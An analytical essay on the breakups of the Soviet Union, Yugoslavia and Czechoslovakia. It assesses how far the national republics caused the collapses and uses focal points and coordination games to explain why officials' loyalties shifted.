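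Bunce's argument therefore depends on what each leader wanted once his first choice was no longer possible. One difficulty is that Serbia had already gained some influence. From 1989, Milošević could usually count on half the votes in the federal Presidency, yet he was no more willing to compromise than before.

### How Yeltsin came to accept the borders

Yeltsin did not accept the republics' borders at first. His press secretary's August 1991 warning about borders, which alarmed Kravchuk, applied to every departing republic except the Baltic three. RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 162* (1991) described the warning as an obvious attempt to discourage others from leaving. In its assessment, Kazakhstan had the most to fear, because Slavs were the great majority in most of its north.

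Other politicians in Moscow kept raising the issue that autumn. Vladislav Zubok's history *Collapse* recounts that Oleg Rumyantsev, head of the Russian parliament's constitutional committee, warned that the question of Crimea would come up if Ukraine separated. Gorbachev's aide Georgy Shakhnazarov wanted Russia to declare that Crimea, the Donbas and southern Ukraine were historically Russian and that it would not give them up if Ukraine left.

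Yeltsin, by contrast, called Crimea "the sovereign business of the Ukrainian state" at a press conference with Leonid Kravchuk on 4 November. On 21 November he asked Galina Starovoitova, his adviser on nationalities, how Ukraine would vote in its referendum. She predicted that at least three-quarters of voters would choose independence. Yeltsin told her that this could not be true, that Crimea was Russian and that everyone east of the Dnieper leaned towards Russia. After she took him through her data for about forty minutes, he said that Russia would recognise the result.

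He had strong practical reasons to do so. His government was preparing to free prices, and that month it was also taking over the union's bank branches, its gold and diamonds, and its oil and gas companies. He wanted foreign governments to treat Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, and a territorial dispute would have put that at risk.

Nuclear weapons were also stationed in Ukraine. During talks on gas prices that autumn, Yeltsin's vice-president, Alexander Rutskoy, told Ukrainian officials not to be so stubborn "with a nuclear power". They answered that they had nuclear weapons too. Newspapers wrote about a possible Russian strike on Ukraine, and Yeltsin had to explain the remark away.

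Most of this fits Bunce's account, because Yeltsin gave up territory and received the centre's assets, a free hand with reform and the end of Gorbachev's presidency. But Rumyantsev and Shakhnazarov show that any Russian leader could have claimed Ukrainian land. Russia's position in the union made such a claim less attractive to Yeltsin, though a different leader might still have made one.

### The Yugoslav federal army

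Yugoslavia's army had grown out of the Partisans, the communist resistance of the Second World War, and its generals saw it as their duty to defend socialism at home as well as the country's borders. From the early 1970s the army had its own representatives at the top of the party. It played a part in the Croatian crisis of those years and intervened in Kosovo in 1981 and 1989. After Tito died and the party split along republic lines, the army was the last strong institution committed to keeping the country together.

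Yugoslavia's military chain of command was unusually confused. Bunce writes that an order to use force could have come from the state Presidency, the party leadership, the prime minister or the defence minister.

Even so, the generals hesitated to act without permission. Janez Drnovšek, then Slovenia's member of the Presidency, describes in *Escape from Hell* how Borisav Jović, who chaired the Presidency in early 1991, tried to win special powers for the army by calling sessions at ever shorter notice, in the evening and at night. Drnovšek argued against one decree on the grounds that it would be unlawful without a state of emergency, and found that this carried some weight with the defence minister, Veljko Kadijević. In Drnovšek's experience, Kadijević always avoided acting without a law or a Presidency decision to cover him.

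Kadijević went to Moscow in March 1991, while the Presidency was debating the state of emergency. In *Kadijevic Cussed and Yelled*, an interview with Vasovic (1992), Drnovšek said that the members had no official word of the trip and that he learned of it from the prime minister. According to an account on the history website YU Historija, Kadijević himself preferred a military coup against the Slovenian and Croatian leaderships, the Presidency and the federal government. But he did not carry one out when the Presidency refused to declare the emergency. The Presidency could no longer govern the country, but its refusal held back the army for a few more months.

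Serbia then helped to remove this restraint. In May 1991, Serbia and its allies blocked the Croat Stjepan Mesić from becoming chairman of the Presidency, who also commanded the armed forces (Los Angeles Times, 1991). In late June, after Slovenia declared independence, federal troops moved to retake its border crossings, and Slovenia's Territorial Defence fought back. Peščanik's *The break up of Yugoslavia part II* quotes Jović's diary, in which he and Milošević tell Kadijević to hit the Slovenes with everything, including the air force, and then withdraw. The fighting lasted ten days. Few Serbs lived in Slovenia, and according to Bunce, Milošević had already secretly agreed with Milan Kučan to let Slovenia leave.

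In Croatia the army stayed and fought alongside Serb insurgents. There is some evidence that it had prepared by disarming the republics' territorial forces, which left the Croatian government short of weapons. Kadijević and his chief of staff wavered for much of 1991 between saving Yugoslavia and building a larger Serbia, but the Serbian leaders increasingly made the decisions. Jović wrote on 6 October that policy "must come from us, not from them [the generals]", and Peščanik reports that Milošević agreed.

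The Soviet army had a much stronger habit of obeying civilians than the Yugoslav army did, and its officers trained mainly for war abroad. Its troops did kill civilians at home, in Tbilisi in 1989, Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in 1991. But these operations were short, and in the autumn of 1991 the generals turned down invitations to become more involved.

By then the army was also disintegrating. The defence minister told the republics' leaders on 4 November that several republics would let their recruits serve only at home, and that he could not afford to maintain the troops still in Germany. Ukraine was taking over the units on its territory and doubling their pay. If Yeltsin had wanted to fight for Crimea, he would have struggled to find willing soldiers.

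### Czechoslovakia divides

Czechoslovakia became a federation only in 1969, the year after the Soviet invasion. Its constitution protected the Slovaks, who were about a third of the population, from being outvoted. In one chamber of the federal parliament, 75 Czech and 75 Slovak deputies voted separately on important matters. An ordinary law then needed a majority of each group, and a constitutional change needed three-fifths of each. By Hughes's figures, as few as 38 deputies could therefore block a law, and 31 could block a constitutional reform. These rules had little effect while the Communist Party decided everything, but they became very important after it lost power in 1989.

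In June 1992 Klaus won the election in the Czech lands and Vladimír Mečiar won in Slovakia. Klaus wanted rapid market reform and a single federal state that could carry it out. Mečiar wanted a confederation and slower reform, since Slovakia depended more on outdated arms factories and had much higher unemployment. Slovak deputies could block Klaus's programme, and he came to prefer a separate Czech state to a federation he could not govern. Mečiar had threatened to leave mainly to bargain, but he could also keep power in a separate Slovakia.

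Neither the public nor President Václav Havel wanted to divide the country, and the two leaders did not hold a referendum. The federal parliament voted in November to dissolve the federation, which ended on 31 December.

Bunce sees Klaus as another Yeltsin, who accepted a smaller state in exchange for more reform and probably more power. This is convincing, but Czechoslovakia was an easy case. The Czech republic was 94 percent Czech and the Slovak republic was 86 percent Slovak, so there was hardly any territory to fight over. Vujačić (2015), in *Nationalism, Myth, and the State in Russia and Serbia*, leaves the country out of his comparison partly because it had no major territorial dispute. Bunce's argument therefore depends mainly on the contrast between Russia and Serbia, which differed in many ways besides their institutions.

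### What Russians and Serbs remembered

The sociologist Veljko Vujačić accepts that institutions, money and leaders all mattered. He adds that Russians and Serbs had learned to think very differently about the state.

In Vujačić's account, educated Russians had long distinguished the official Russia of the state from the real Russia of the people. Serfdom and the tsars' police gave them reason to see the state as alien, and Stalin's war on the peasantry and his labour camps gave their descendants new reasons. When hardliners appealed to Russians to save the Soviet state in 1991, many saw it as the persecutor of their families. Yeltsin drew on this feeling in an appeal to the soldiers sent to Lithuania in January 1991, which Vujačić quotes in his Wilson Center essay. He told them that each was "a grain of sand in the sand castle of our Empire".

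Serbs remembered their state as something that protected them. They had created it by rebelling against the Ottoman Empire and had defended it in the First World War, losing about 27 percent of the population, according to a figure Dragovic-Soso quotes from the book. Many later saw Yugoslavia as their own state too, because it united nearly all Serbs in one country.

The Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia had the memories that mattered most in 1991. During the Second World War both lands were part of the Independent State of Croatia, a fascist state allied with Nazi Germany, and about half of its victims were Serbs. Serbs from these lands still made up three-fifths of the Partisans in the autumn of 1943. Their families had good reason to fear an independent Croatia and to trust the federal army. Russians in Ukraine had no comparable memory of Ukrainian rule, since Stalin and the Nazis had killed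 both Russians and Ukrainians. In December 1991 a majority of voters supported Ukrainian independence even in Crimea, where most people were Russian.

Vujačić thinks that Serbia could have prevented the war by accepting the confederation that Slovenia and Croatia proposed, much as Russia accepted the Commonwealth of Independent States. The Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia would then have had minority status, and Croatia's government made that prospect look worse than it needed to. Sabrina Ramet notes in her chapter *Civil War* that the Serbs refused a confederation and the Croats refused to give Croatia's Serbs political autonomy.

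Explanations of this kind are hard to test, and Vujačić grants that he cannot measure the influence of memory precisely. Dragovic-Soso, who admires the book, raises the more serious problem that in 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, amid considerable nostalgia for the Soviet state. Vujačić answers that this came from new circumstances, not a delayed reaction to 1991. But if the same history can support opposite policies in 1991 and 2014, it cannot have determined either of them.

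Bunce's argument fits 2014 somewhat better. By then Russia had its own army, security services and national television, and its leaders resented its loss of standing. In those respects it had become more like the Serbia of 1991.

### How peaceful was the Soviet breakup?

Hughes rejects the contrast between a peaceful Soviet breakup and a violent Yugoslav one. Bunce covers only the events around the formal end of each state and treats Chechnya as a later struggle. Hughes replies that the wars in Chechnya and Tajikistan were among the bloodiest in the region and grew out of the politics of the collapse, so they should count as part of the breakup. He also complains that she ignores how widely both countries had dispersed their weapons. This is unfair regarding Yugoslavia, since she discusses the republics' territorial forces, but she says little about who got hold of Soviet arms.

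The war over Nagorno-Karabakh strengthens his case. It began as communal violence in 1988, well before the Soviet Union ended, and had killed perhaps 30,000 people by 1994. The civil war in Tajikistan, which started in 1992, and the two wars in Chechnya each killed several tens of thousands by most estimates. Together these wars may well have killed as many people as Yugoslavia's. A count that includes Kosovo, where war began in 1998, should also include Chechnya, where it began in 1994.

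But the Soviet Union had about twelve times as many people as Yugoslavia. At Yugoslavia's death rate, its breakup would have killed around 1.6 million. Hughes is right that "peaceful" is the wrong word for the Soviet breakup, but it killed a much smaller share of the population.

The wars also happened in different places. Vujačić points out that Soviet violence was on the periphery and did not set the largest nations, the Russians and Ukrainians, against each other. In Yugoslavia, the outlying republics of Slovenia and Macedonia saw little fighting, while Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims fought in the middle of the country. The worst Soviet wars were mostly about autonomous units, such as Karabakh and Chechnya, or about who would rule inside a republic, as in Tajikistan. These wars do not contradict Bunce's argument, which is about how the core republic treated the other republics.

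Moldova is the hardest case for her argument. In 1992 Russian troops stationed there helped separatists in Transnistria, a largely Russian-speaking strip, defeat the Moldovan government. This resembled what the Yugoslav army had done in Croatia the year before. But the war lasted only a few months, and Russia neither annexed Transnistria nor recognised it as a state. Yeltsin also upheld the republic borders against separatists within Russia, and went to war in Chechnya to stop it from leaving.

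## Did the republics cause the breakups or only give them their shape?

The claim that the republics caused the breakups can mean several things. Each version depends on a claim about what would have happened in a Soviet Union or a Yugoslavia without national republics.

- The republics weakened the centre. Without them, the federal government would have been stronger in the late 1980s.
- The republics turned a weakened regime into a broken state. Without them, communist rule might still have ended, but the country would have survived, as Poland and Hungary did.
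- The republics only decided where the state broke. Without them, it would have come apart anyway, along other lines.

The republics could have both weakened the centre and caused the state to break up. But if the state would have broken up anyway, the republics did not cause the breakup.

### Nine communist states

Hughes counts nine communist states in Eastern Europe. The three that were federations all broke up. The other six were unitary, meaning they had no self-governing republics, and none of them split, though East Germany joined West Germany.

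Communists had created federations in the countries where national divisions were deepest, so this is weaker evidence against the republics than it looks. Poland, Hungary and East Germany had few minorities that could have seceded. Leff (1999), in *Democratization and Disintegration in Multinational States*, draws a more useful contrast with minorities in unitary states, who had no parliament or government of their own. Bulgaria's communists closed Turkish schools in the 1980s and forced Turks to change their names. Hundreds of thousands of Turks left the country in the summer of 1989, but they had no institution through which to secede.

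Turks were only about a tenth of Bulgaria's population, and Hungarians were a smaller share of Romania's, while Russians were barely half of the Soviet population. No unitary communist state in Europe was nearly as ethnically divided as the Soviet Union, so the comparison cannot show whether a unitary state with such divisions would have held together.

The three federations were not independent tests either, because Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had both borrowed from the Soviet design and all three broke up within about eighteen months of one another. Hughes thinks Mikhail Gorbachev's policies also widened the quarrel between Czechs and Slovaks.

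### Did the republics weaken the centre?

Valerie Bunce's *Subversive Institutions* (1999) makes the most general case that communist rulers built the institutions that later brought them down. King (2000) sets out Bunce's argument in a long review, *Post-Postcommunism*.

Communist parties controlled almost every organisation, from trade unions to chess clubs, and used them to pass instructions downwards. Leaders had few reliable ways of learning how well those instructions worked. As their societies became more complicated, leaders could no longer run everything by command, so they made concessions in return for cooperation. Moscow allowed its Eastern European allies some freedom in foreign policy, central officials ignored inflated production reports from the regions, and governments supplied the public with cheap consumer goods.

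Power and resources therefore moved steadily away from the top. By the 1980s the institutions had come, in Bunce's words, to "divide and weaken the powerful, homogenize and strengthen the weak". The leaders were divided, and reform gave people ways to express discontent without giving officials the means to respond.

Most of Bunce's explanation of why communist regimes grew weak applies to Poland and Hungary as much as to the Soviet Union. Her theory gives republics a large role in explaining why some states broke up, but a much smaller one in explaining why the regimes weakened.

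Hughes objects that such theories do not easily explain the decades when the federations were stable. The federations survived even after Stalin's death, when the authorities used much less force, and he infers that many people accepted the federal system as legitimate. Bunce answers that scholars should study institutions "as films, not snapshots", because the same arrangement can have opposite effects at different times. That is reasonable, but something other than the republics must then explain the timing of the Soviet crisis. Hughes's inference is also doubtful, since Roeder's account of officials who kept order to protect their careers would explain the stability equally well.

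Gorbachev is the obvious explanation for the timing of the Soviet breakup. *The Problems of "Stateness" and Transitions* stresses that no group forced him to begin his reforms. According to Hughes, Gorbachev misjudged how quickly they would work. The economic benefits would have taken years, while greater freedom of speech and contested elections were destabilising almost at once. He also refused to rely on force to stay in power.

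Other scholars put more weight on the economy and on events inside the ruling elite. Beissinger (2009), in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, names Jerry Hough, Steven Solnick and Stephen Kotkin as examples of writers who give nationalism a minor role. Such accounts emphasise economic decline, a discredited ideology, the cost of competing with the United States, and officials who wanted to enrich themselves.

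Beissinger points out that China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba had many of these serious problems too, but their communist parties stayed in power. Their leaders never allowed a political opening like Gorbachev's. Their parties could also present themselves as defenders of the nation, which was much harder for parties that owed their position to Moscow.

Linz and Stepan add that political breakdown came before the worst of the economic crisis and deepened it. This is clearest in Yugoslavia, where Ante Marković cut inflation from four digits to two in the first half of 1990, before the political crisis destroyed his programme. The argument is less convincing for the Soviet Union, whose economy had been in trouble since the 1970s.

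Once they had elected governments, the Soviet republics did weaken the centre further by keeping tax revenue and failing to supply soldiers. Linz and Stepan report that at the end of 1990 Latvia was meeting 39.5 percent of its conscription quota and Georgia 18.5 percent, and that Georgia's figure had fallen to 8.2 percent by mid-1991. But the city of Moscow had met only half of its quota by then, so young men were avoiding the army even where nobody was trying to secede.

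A Soviet Union without republics would probably have entered Gorbachev's reforms about as weak as the real one did, though it might have declined more slowly after 1989. In Yugoslavia the republics weakened the state far more, and earlier, because the 1974 constitution had already given them money and vetoes. A unitary Yugoslavia would have had a formally stronger government, but the kingdom that preceded Tito's federation was unitary for most of its existence, and disputes between Serbs and Croats had paralysed it too.

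### The order of the elections

Linz and Stepan's main argument is about the order of elections. After the dictator Francisco Franco died, Spain elected a national parliament in 1977, and Catalans and Basques elected regional parliaments only in 1980, so parties first had to compete across the whole country. Linz and Stepan think this gave Spain's government democratic authority and made it easier for people to feel both Catalan and Spanish.

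The Soviet Union did hold a union-wide election first, in March 1989, but it was only partly free. The Communist Party was the only legal party. It and its affiliated organisations filled a third of the 2,250 seats without facing the voters, and a quarter of the contests had a single candidate. The resulting Congress chose a smaller working parliament. Boris Yeltsin had won 89 percent of the vote in Moscow, but he got a seat in the smaller parliament only because another deputy gave one up.

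The republics dropped most of these restrictions in 1990, so their parliaments had a better claim to speak for voters than the union's parliament. The republics' election campaigns also pushed candidates towards national demands, since no new party was competing across the whole union. By Georgia's election in October 1990, even the republic's Communists were calling for independence. The winner, Zviad Gamsakhurdia, had described mixed marriages as "fatal to the Georgian family". Abkhazia and South Ossetia had declared sovereignty in the two months before the vote.

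Linz and Stepan consider a counterfactual in which the whole Soviet Union held a free, multi-party election in 1989. The winner would have had a mandate to match Yeltsin's, which Gorbachev never had. But they concede that no election would have kept the Baltic republics in the union, and probably not Georgia either. They suggest that Gorbachev should have let the Baltic peoples vote on membership in August 1989, fifty years after the pact between Hitler and Stalin, and let them leave peacefully if they chose to.

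Czechoslovakia is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it held free elections to its federal and republic parliaments on the same days in June 1990 and still broke up. Leff's evidence suggests that the republics' institutions divided Czechoslovak politics whatever the order of voting. Before the Second World War, when the country was unitary, some parties competed everywhere and others only in one region. Between 1945 and 1948 Slovakia had its own legislature, and the countrywide parties disappeared. The election rules after 1989 had a similar effect, because a party could enter the federal parliament by reaching the minimum share of the vote in just one republic.

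Leff argues more broadly that theories of democratisation usually describe one negotiation, between a government and its opposition in the capital. In these federations, each republic had its own contest for power, and reform moved faster in some than in others. The Lithuanian opposition had won a multi-party election while Turkmenistan's old leaders were still firmly in charge. Gorbachev could not find a pace of reform that suited both. A free union-wide election would have helped him but would not have removed this difficulty.

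### The danger of a core republic

Henry Hale thinks the more basic mistake was to give the largest nation a republic of its own. The Russian republic easily met his definition of a core republic, which is a unit that has a majority of the federation's population or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than that of the next largest unit.

Hale tests the idea by comparing the Soviet Union with the Russian Federation after 1991. Both had a recent communist past, an economic crisis and dozens of national territories, and many observers expected Russia to break up next. But unlike the Soviet Union, the Russian Federation had no Russian republic. It consisted of 32 ethnic regions and 57 others, most of them ordinary provinces, and its Russians were spread across all of them. Hale expected this difference to matter in three ways.

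| Mechanism | Soviet Union | Russian Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Dual power: a second government claims authority over the same people | Yeltsin's government claimed the union's taxes, property and troops | Governors defied Moscow separately, and none could replace it |
| Security fears: smaller nations feel threatened by the core republic | Ukraine's leaders feared a Russia that was taking over the union | No single Russian government stood over the minorities, and the president could offer them special terms |
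| Imagined community: people can picture the core nation as a separate state | Russia already had borders, a parliament and a president | Hale found no proposal for a state made up of the 57 regions |

The governors of the Russian provinces complained that the ethnic republics got better terms, much as Yeltsin had complained that Russia subsidised the rest of the union. Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin's home province, declared itself the Urals Republic in 1993. By 2000, according to a newspaper estimate, as much as 30 percent of regional legislation violated federal law. After Russia's financial collapse in August 1998, many provinces restricted the movement of goods across their borders, and Sverdlovsk's governor considered issuing a "Urals franc".

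All this resembled 1990, but the governors never managed to act together. Yeltsin and his successor, Vladimir Putin, signed 42 treaties with individual regions by 2001. One treaty drew Orenburg province away from a plan to unite several provinces in a larger Urals republic.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman puts more weight on money. In his account, which King also reviews, Yeltsin's government sent extra funds to the regions most likely to cause trouble. Governors used the money to pay wages and pensions, and voters rewarded both the governors and Yeltsin. King wonders whether voters were responding to the money or local bosses delivered their votes. In either case, Hale replies, Yeltsin could make such payments because no Russian republic could stop him, whereas Yeltsin himself had stopped Gorbachev.

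Other differences between the Russian Federation and the Soviet Union weaken Hale's comparison. About 85 percent of the Russian Federation's population was Russian, and non-Russians were a majority in only five of its 21 ethnic republics. Its ethnic regions were also less likely than the Soviet Union's to have a foreign border. Hale answers that these facts explain why minorities might have been less eager to leave, but that it was Russia's own government that joined with Ukraine and Belarus to end the Soviet Union. This is a good answer for December 1991, but it does little to explain Lithuania, which had declared independence more than two months before Yeltsin became head of the Russian parliament.

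In a wider survey, Hale found that every collapsed ethnofederal state had contained a core region. India, Spain and Switzerland, which have none, have survived. Belgium has one but has also survived, which Hale attributes to its elaborate power-sharing rules.

The other communist cases support Hale's theory less than this result suggests. Czechoslovakia had only two republics, and a federation of two nearly always has a core republic by his test. Serbia passed the test by only about two percentage points, and Slovenia and Croatia were the first to leave. Fear of Serbia fits the theory well, but Serbia did not replace the federal government as Russia did. The theory works best for the Soviet Union in 1991, where it explains things that theories about discontented minorities cannot.

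### How protest spread

Beissinger criticizes purely institutional explanations for leaving out the crowds. He collected information on thousands of demonstrations across the Soviet Union and recorded what the protesters demanded. In *Sources for the Compilation of Event Data in a Revolutionary Context*, an appendix to his book on the Soviet collapse, he explains that this was harder than it would have been in an open and settled country.

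He compared demonstrations that made national but not democratic demands with those that made democratic but not national ones. The national protests were almost three times as common and drew ten times as many people. Protests that combined both kinds of demand drew five times as many people as the purely democratic ones. The gap between national and economic demands was even wider, although living standards were falling sharply.

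The numbers show what led people to protest, but not why the state collapsed. They also can't be used to separate national feeling from the help that republic newspapers, writers' unions and officials gave national movements. Beissinger himself finds that protest was related to a nation's rank in the federal hierarchy, as well as to its size, how urban it was and how far its members had adopted Russian culture.

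His most important argument is that the protests were connected. The first very large ones began in Armenia in February 1988, over Nagorno-Karabakh, and brought up to a million people onto the streets of Yerevan. By June, activists from Ukraine, Armenia, Georgia and the three Baltic republics had formed a coordinating committee. Baltic movements sent documents and advice to other republics, partly because they knew that Moscow could crush them if they stood alone. In 1990 even an island in the Soviet Far East declared sovereignty. When Russia declared sovereignty, the Politburo member Vadim Medvedev said that a sovereign Russia was "the golden daydream of the Balts".

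The protests also wore down the forces meant to stop them. After soldiers killed demonstrators in Tbilisi in April 1989, every use of the army became a political scandal. Most of the officers who commanded key units during the August 1991 coup had already helped suppress national unrest elsewhere. Beissinger thinks this experience helps explain why they refused to attack a crowd in Moscow. He also thinks the authorities could easily have ended the protests by force in 1988 or early 1989, so the outcome depended on decisions as well as institutions.

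People could protest without having a republic. Crimean Tatars, whose autonomous republic Moscow had abolished, were among the first to demonstrate, in 1987. Coal miners in Ukraine, Siberia and Kazakhstan held huge strikes in 1989. But neither group had a parliament that could turn its demands into law or a government that could withhold tax money from Moscow. Estonians had both. Protest pushed their parliament to stop obeying Moscow, and because they had a parliament, the protest led to a rival government.

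### Could the regime have ended without the state?

There are two ways to imagine a Soviet Union that kept together after communism, and they give different answers.

If the Bolsheviks had never created national republics at all, the nations themselves might have developed differently. In *Nationalism in the USSR*, Shcherbak (2013) studied 49 Soviet ethnic regions across the Soviet period and concluded that the growth of national schools, languages and cultural institutions had indirectly strengthened the political movements of the late 1980s. He also cites Keith Darden's comparison of two neighbouring parts of western Ukraine. Austria had encouraged Ukrainian schooling in one, and Hungary had opposed it in the other, Transcarpathia. After the Second World War, Ukrainian insurgents fought Soviet rule in the first area, but there were none in Transcarpathia.

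This suggests that a unitary Soviet Union might have produced weaker national movements. But it might also have provoked stronger ones by forcing Russian on everyone. Too much would have been different for anyone to predict the result confidently.

A smaller counterfactual keeps the other fourteen republics but divides Russia into provinces. Yeltsin would then have had no Russian presidency from which to oppose the coup or end the union. The Baltic republics would probably still have left, and perhaps Georgia, Armenia and Moldova. Whether Ukraine would have left is the hardest to judge. Most of the other republics had leaders who wanted a union, and a smaller one might well have survived. This suggests that the Soviet Union dissolved, rather than only losing some territory, because Russia had its own republic.

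A similarly small change that would have saved Yugoslavia is harder to find. Dividing Serbia would have weakened Slobodan Milošević, but Slovenia and Croatia would still have had their own elected governments, and Belgrade little power to stop them from leaving.

### Putin's time bomb

Vladimir Putin blames the Soviet constitution for the breakup. In his essay *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians* (2021), he called the right to secede "the most dangerous time bomb" under the Soviet state, as quoted in TASS's *Right to secession from USSR was 'time bomb' under its statehood* (2021). He wrote that the bomb went off once the Communist Party lost its leading role. In a speech on 21 February 2022, three days before he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he asked why the Bolsheviks had made nationalists such "generous gifts", including territory, the form of national states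 and the right to leave (*Address by the President of the Russian Federation*, 2022).

The historian Anne Applebaum, quoted in the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Contextualizing Putin's "On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians"*, called the essay "essentially a call to arms". The essay's history has some truth in it. Brubaker and many other scholars agree that giving nations the form of states had dangerous consequences that the Bolsheviks did not intend. But the secession clause is the weakest part of Putin's case, since no republic left by using it. Tatarstan declared sovereignty without a right to secede, and Yugoslavia broke up although its constitution was vague about who held such a right.

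Research on the civil war also explains why the Bolsheviks needed to make the gifts that Putin questioned. Shcherbak writes that a revolt by Ukrainian peasants in 1919 convinced them that they could not ignore nationalism. He thinks their opponents, the Whites, lost partly because they fought for a "united and inseparable Russia". Without the promise of national republics, the Bolsheviks might not have recovered Ukraine. Putin's charge also fits badly with Russia's role, because its leaders did more than those of any other republic to end the union.

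### Would the state have broken somewhere else?

The best evidence on this question comes from the Russian Empire, a unitary state in which only Finland and Poland had ever had much autonomy. It still fell apart after 1917, so a multinational state can break up without having national republics.

The Russian Empire, however, broke along very different lines from the Soviet Union. Shcherbak lists more than twenty governments and would-be governments that appeared during the civil war. Some, such as those of Estonia and Georgia, roughly corresponded to later republics, but others did not. A Mountain Republic claimed much of the North Caucasus, supporters of Idel-Ural wanted a state on the Volga, and an autonomous Turkestan claimed land that Moscow later divided among several republics. Their borders overlapped or were never settled, and the Red Army conquered most of them within a few years.

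In 1991 fifteen states appeared at once, with borders that nearly all their leaders accepted. The republics clearly determined where the Soviet Union broke apart. The collapse of the Russian Empire in 1917 does not show that the Soviet Union would have broken up without the republics. The empire collapsed during a world war, with German troops occupying much of its west, and the Soviet centre was much stronger than that when the republics began to challenge it.

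The republics helped determine which places became states, as well as where the borders ran. Turkmenistan and most of the other Central Asian republics would probably not have become independent if new states had appeared only where large numbers of people demanded them.

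## When does a powerless institution become a real one?

In 1985 a Soviet official who followed his republic's parliament against Moscow would have lost at least his job. By the end of 1991 the Soviet government no longer existed, so he could not have kept his job by following Moscow against his republic. Officials' expectations of one another had changed much more in those six years than the republics' borders and ministries had. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain how such expectations can shift.

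### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have done as well, but each person could guess that the other would think of the station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. His students coordinated this way more often than theory predicted, according to the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), which explains the work that won him a share of that year's economics prize.

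The republics' leaders could telephone each other, but Schelling argued that focal points matter even when people can talk, because talks often run down to the last moment, when each side must still guess what the other will accept. A research summary from the American Economic Association describes an experiment in which pairs of players bargained over valuable disks against a 90-second clock. In many pairs, both players claimed the best disk until one gave way just before the end. But in one lopsided layout, the player on the left earned 10 percent more on average over 72 matches, although the advantage was purely psychological. So focal points seem to affect bargaining, but the effect can be modest.

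### Constitutions without an enforcer

Nobody enforces a constitution the way a court enforces a contract. Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, therefore rejects the idea that citizens obey their government because they have in some sense agreed to it. He argues that they mostly acquiesce, because moving to different rules would require many other people to move too. He calls founding a constitution "a massive act of coordination".

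Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, uses similar reasoning to ask why rulers ever respect their citizens' rights. A ruler can ignore a few people who object to an abuse, but he may fall if nearly everyone objects at once. Citizens therefore need to agree on what counts as an abuse, and the limits on a ruler last only while he finds it in his interest to keep them.

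The economist Kaushik Basu argues that a law works as a focal point for the officials who are supposed to enforce it, as Hadfield and Weingast (2014) summarise in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. They complain that most research on the rule of law starts with a government that can already enforce its rules, and so cannot explain how legal order begins where there is none. The Soviet republics had an easier task because their parliaments, courts and constitutions already existed, and officials only had to start taking them seriously.

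Sometimes almost any familiar text can serve as a constitution. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, report that several people in Poland suggested simply adopting some Western European constitution. Hungary kept its communist-era constitution, heavily amended, and the president of its constitutional court said in the 1990s that he saw no great need for a new one because the existing one worked.

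But Calvert and Johnson also think that coordination theories make this look too easy. People have to agree on what a text means, and they go on arguing about it long after they have adopted it. Calvert and Johnson cite the theorist Peter Ordeshook, who warned that ethnicity, language and race can coordinate people too, so a constitution has to compete with them. This happened in Croatia in 1991, where most Croats rallied to the republic and many Croatian Serbs rallied to the Serb nation. Each side coordinated well among its own members, but the two sides went to war with each other.

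### One official's choice

An example with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose an official must either stay loyal to the centre or side with his republic, and the centre falls if most other officials side with theirs. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to him.

| | Most others stay loyal and the centre holds | Most others switch and the centre falls |
|---|---|---|
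| He stays loyal | 1 | 0 |
| He sides with the republic | −3 | 2 |

Suppose he thinks the chance that most others will switch is *p*. Staying loyal is then worth 1 − *p* on average, and siding with the republic is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. He switches when 5*p* − 3 is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above two-thirds.

There are two stable outcomes, one where all the officials stay loyal and one where they all switch, because each wants to do what they expect the others to do. Every official in this example would be better off if all switched, since each would get 2 instead of 1. Yet they could go on obeying the centre for decades, and an observer might easily conclude that they were content with it.

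If the centre stops penalising failed switches, switching is worth 2*p* and beats loyalty when *p* is above one-third. Officials who put the chance of a general switch at 40 or 50 percent would have kept quiet before, but now they change sides. This gives more cautious colleagues a reason to raise their own estimates. Mikhail Gorbachev's mild response to Estonia in 1988 probably had this effect well beyond Estonia.

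### What a public vote changes

An election can move officials from one outcome to the other without changing what any of them wants. An official who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most others will switch stays loyal, because loyalty is worth 0.5 to him and switching −0.5. Suppose his republic's parliament then votes for sovereignty by a huge majority on live television, and he raises his estimate to 80 percent. Loyalty is now worth 0.2 and switching 1, so he switches, even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed.

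Holding the vote in public matters because it shows each official that his colleagues favour the republic and that they know this about one another. If a pollster had told each official the result privately, each would have learned only that his colleagues favoured the republic. Robert Aumann, who developed the formal theory of this difference, called information common knowledge when everybody has it, everybody knows that everybody has it, and so on. The Estonian parliament's televised vote for sovereignty in November 1988 came close to making officials' support for the republic common knowledge.

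The older Soviet elections probably had the opposite effect through the same mechanism. When nearly everyone came out to vote for a single candidate, each person could see that the others were still complying, although the result revealed very little about what people wanted.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a theoretical reason to explain political change through changed expectations rather than changed desires. A theory that lets people's wishes adapt to their circumstances would allow poverty to be "solved" by teaching the poor to enjoy it. He also applies focal points to political office, arguing that a president has power because each person wants to recognise whoever everyone else recognises as president.

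Officials can also wait, an important option that the example leaves out. If waiting is worth 0.5 whatever happens, loyalty is best when *p* is below 50 percent, switching is best when it is above 70 percent, and waiting is best in between. Many officers seem to have been in this middle range during the coup of August 1991. Few placed themselves under Boris Yeltsin's command, but key units refused to storm his parliament, and that was enough for the coup to fail.

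### Why rulers keep bodies that could turn on them

Nearly all dictators create formal institutions, which seems odd if parliaments and republics can become dangerous. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports that between 1946 and 2008 autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time, and that 93 percent of autocracies had a constitution.

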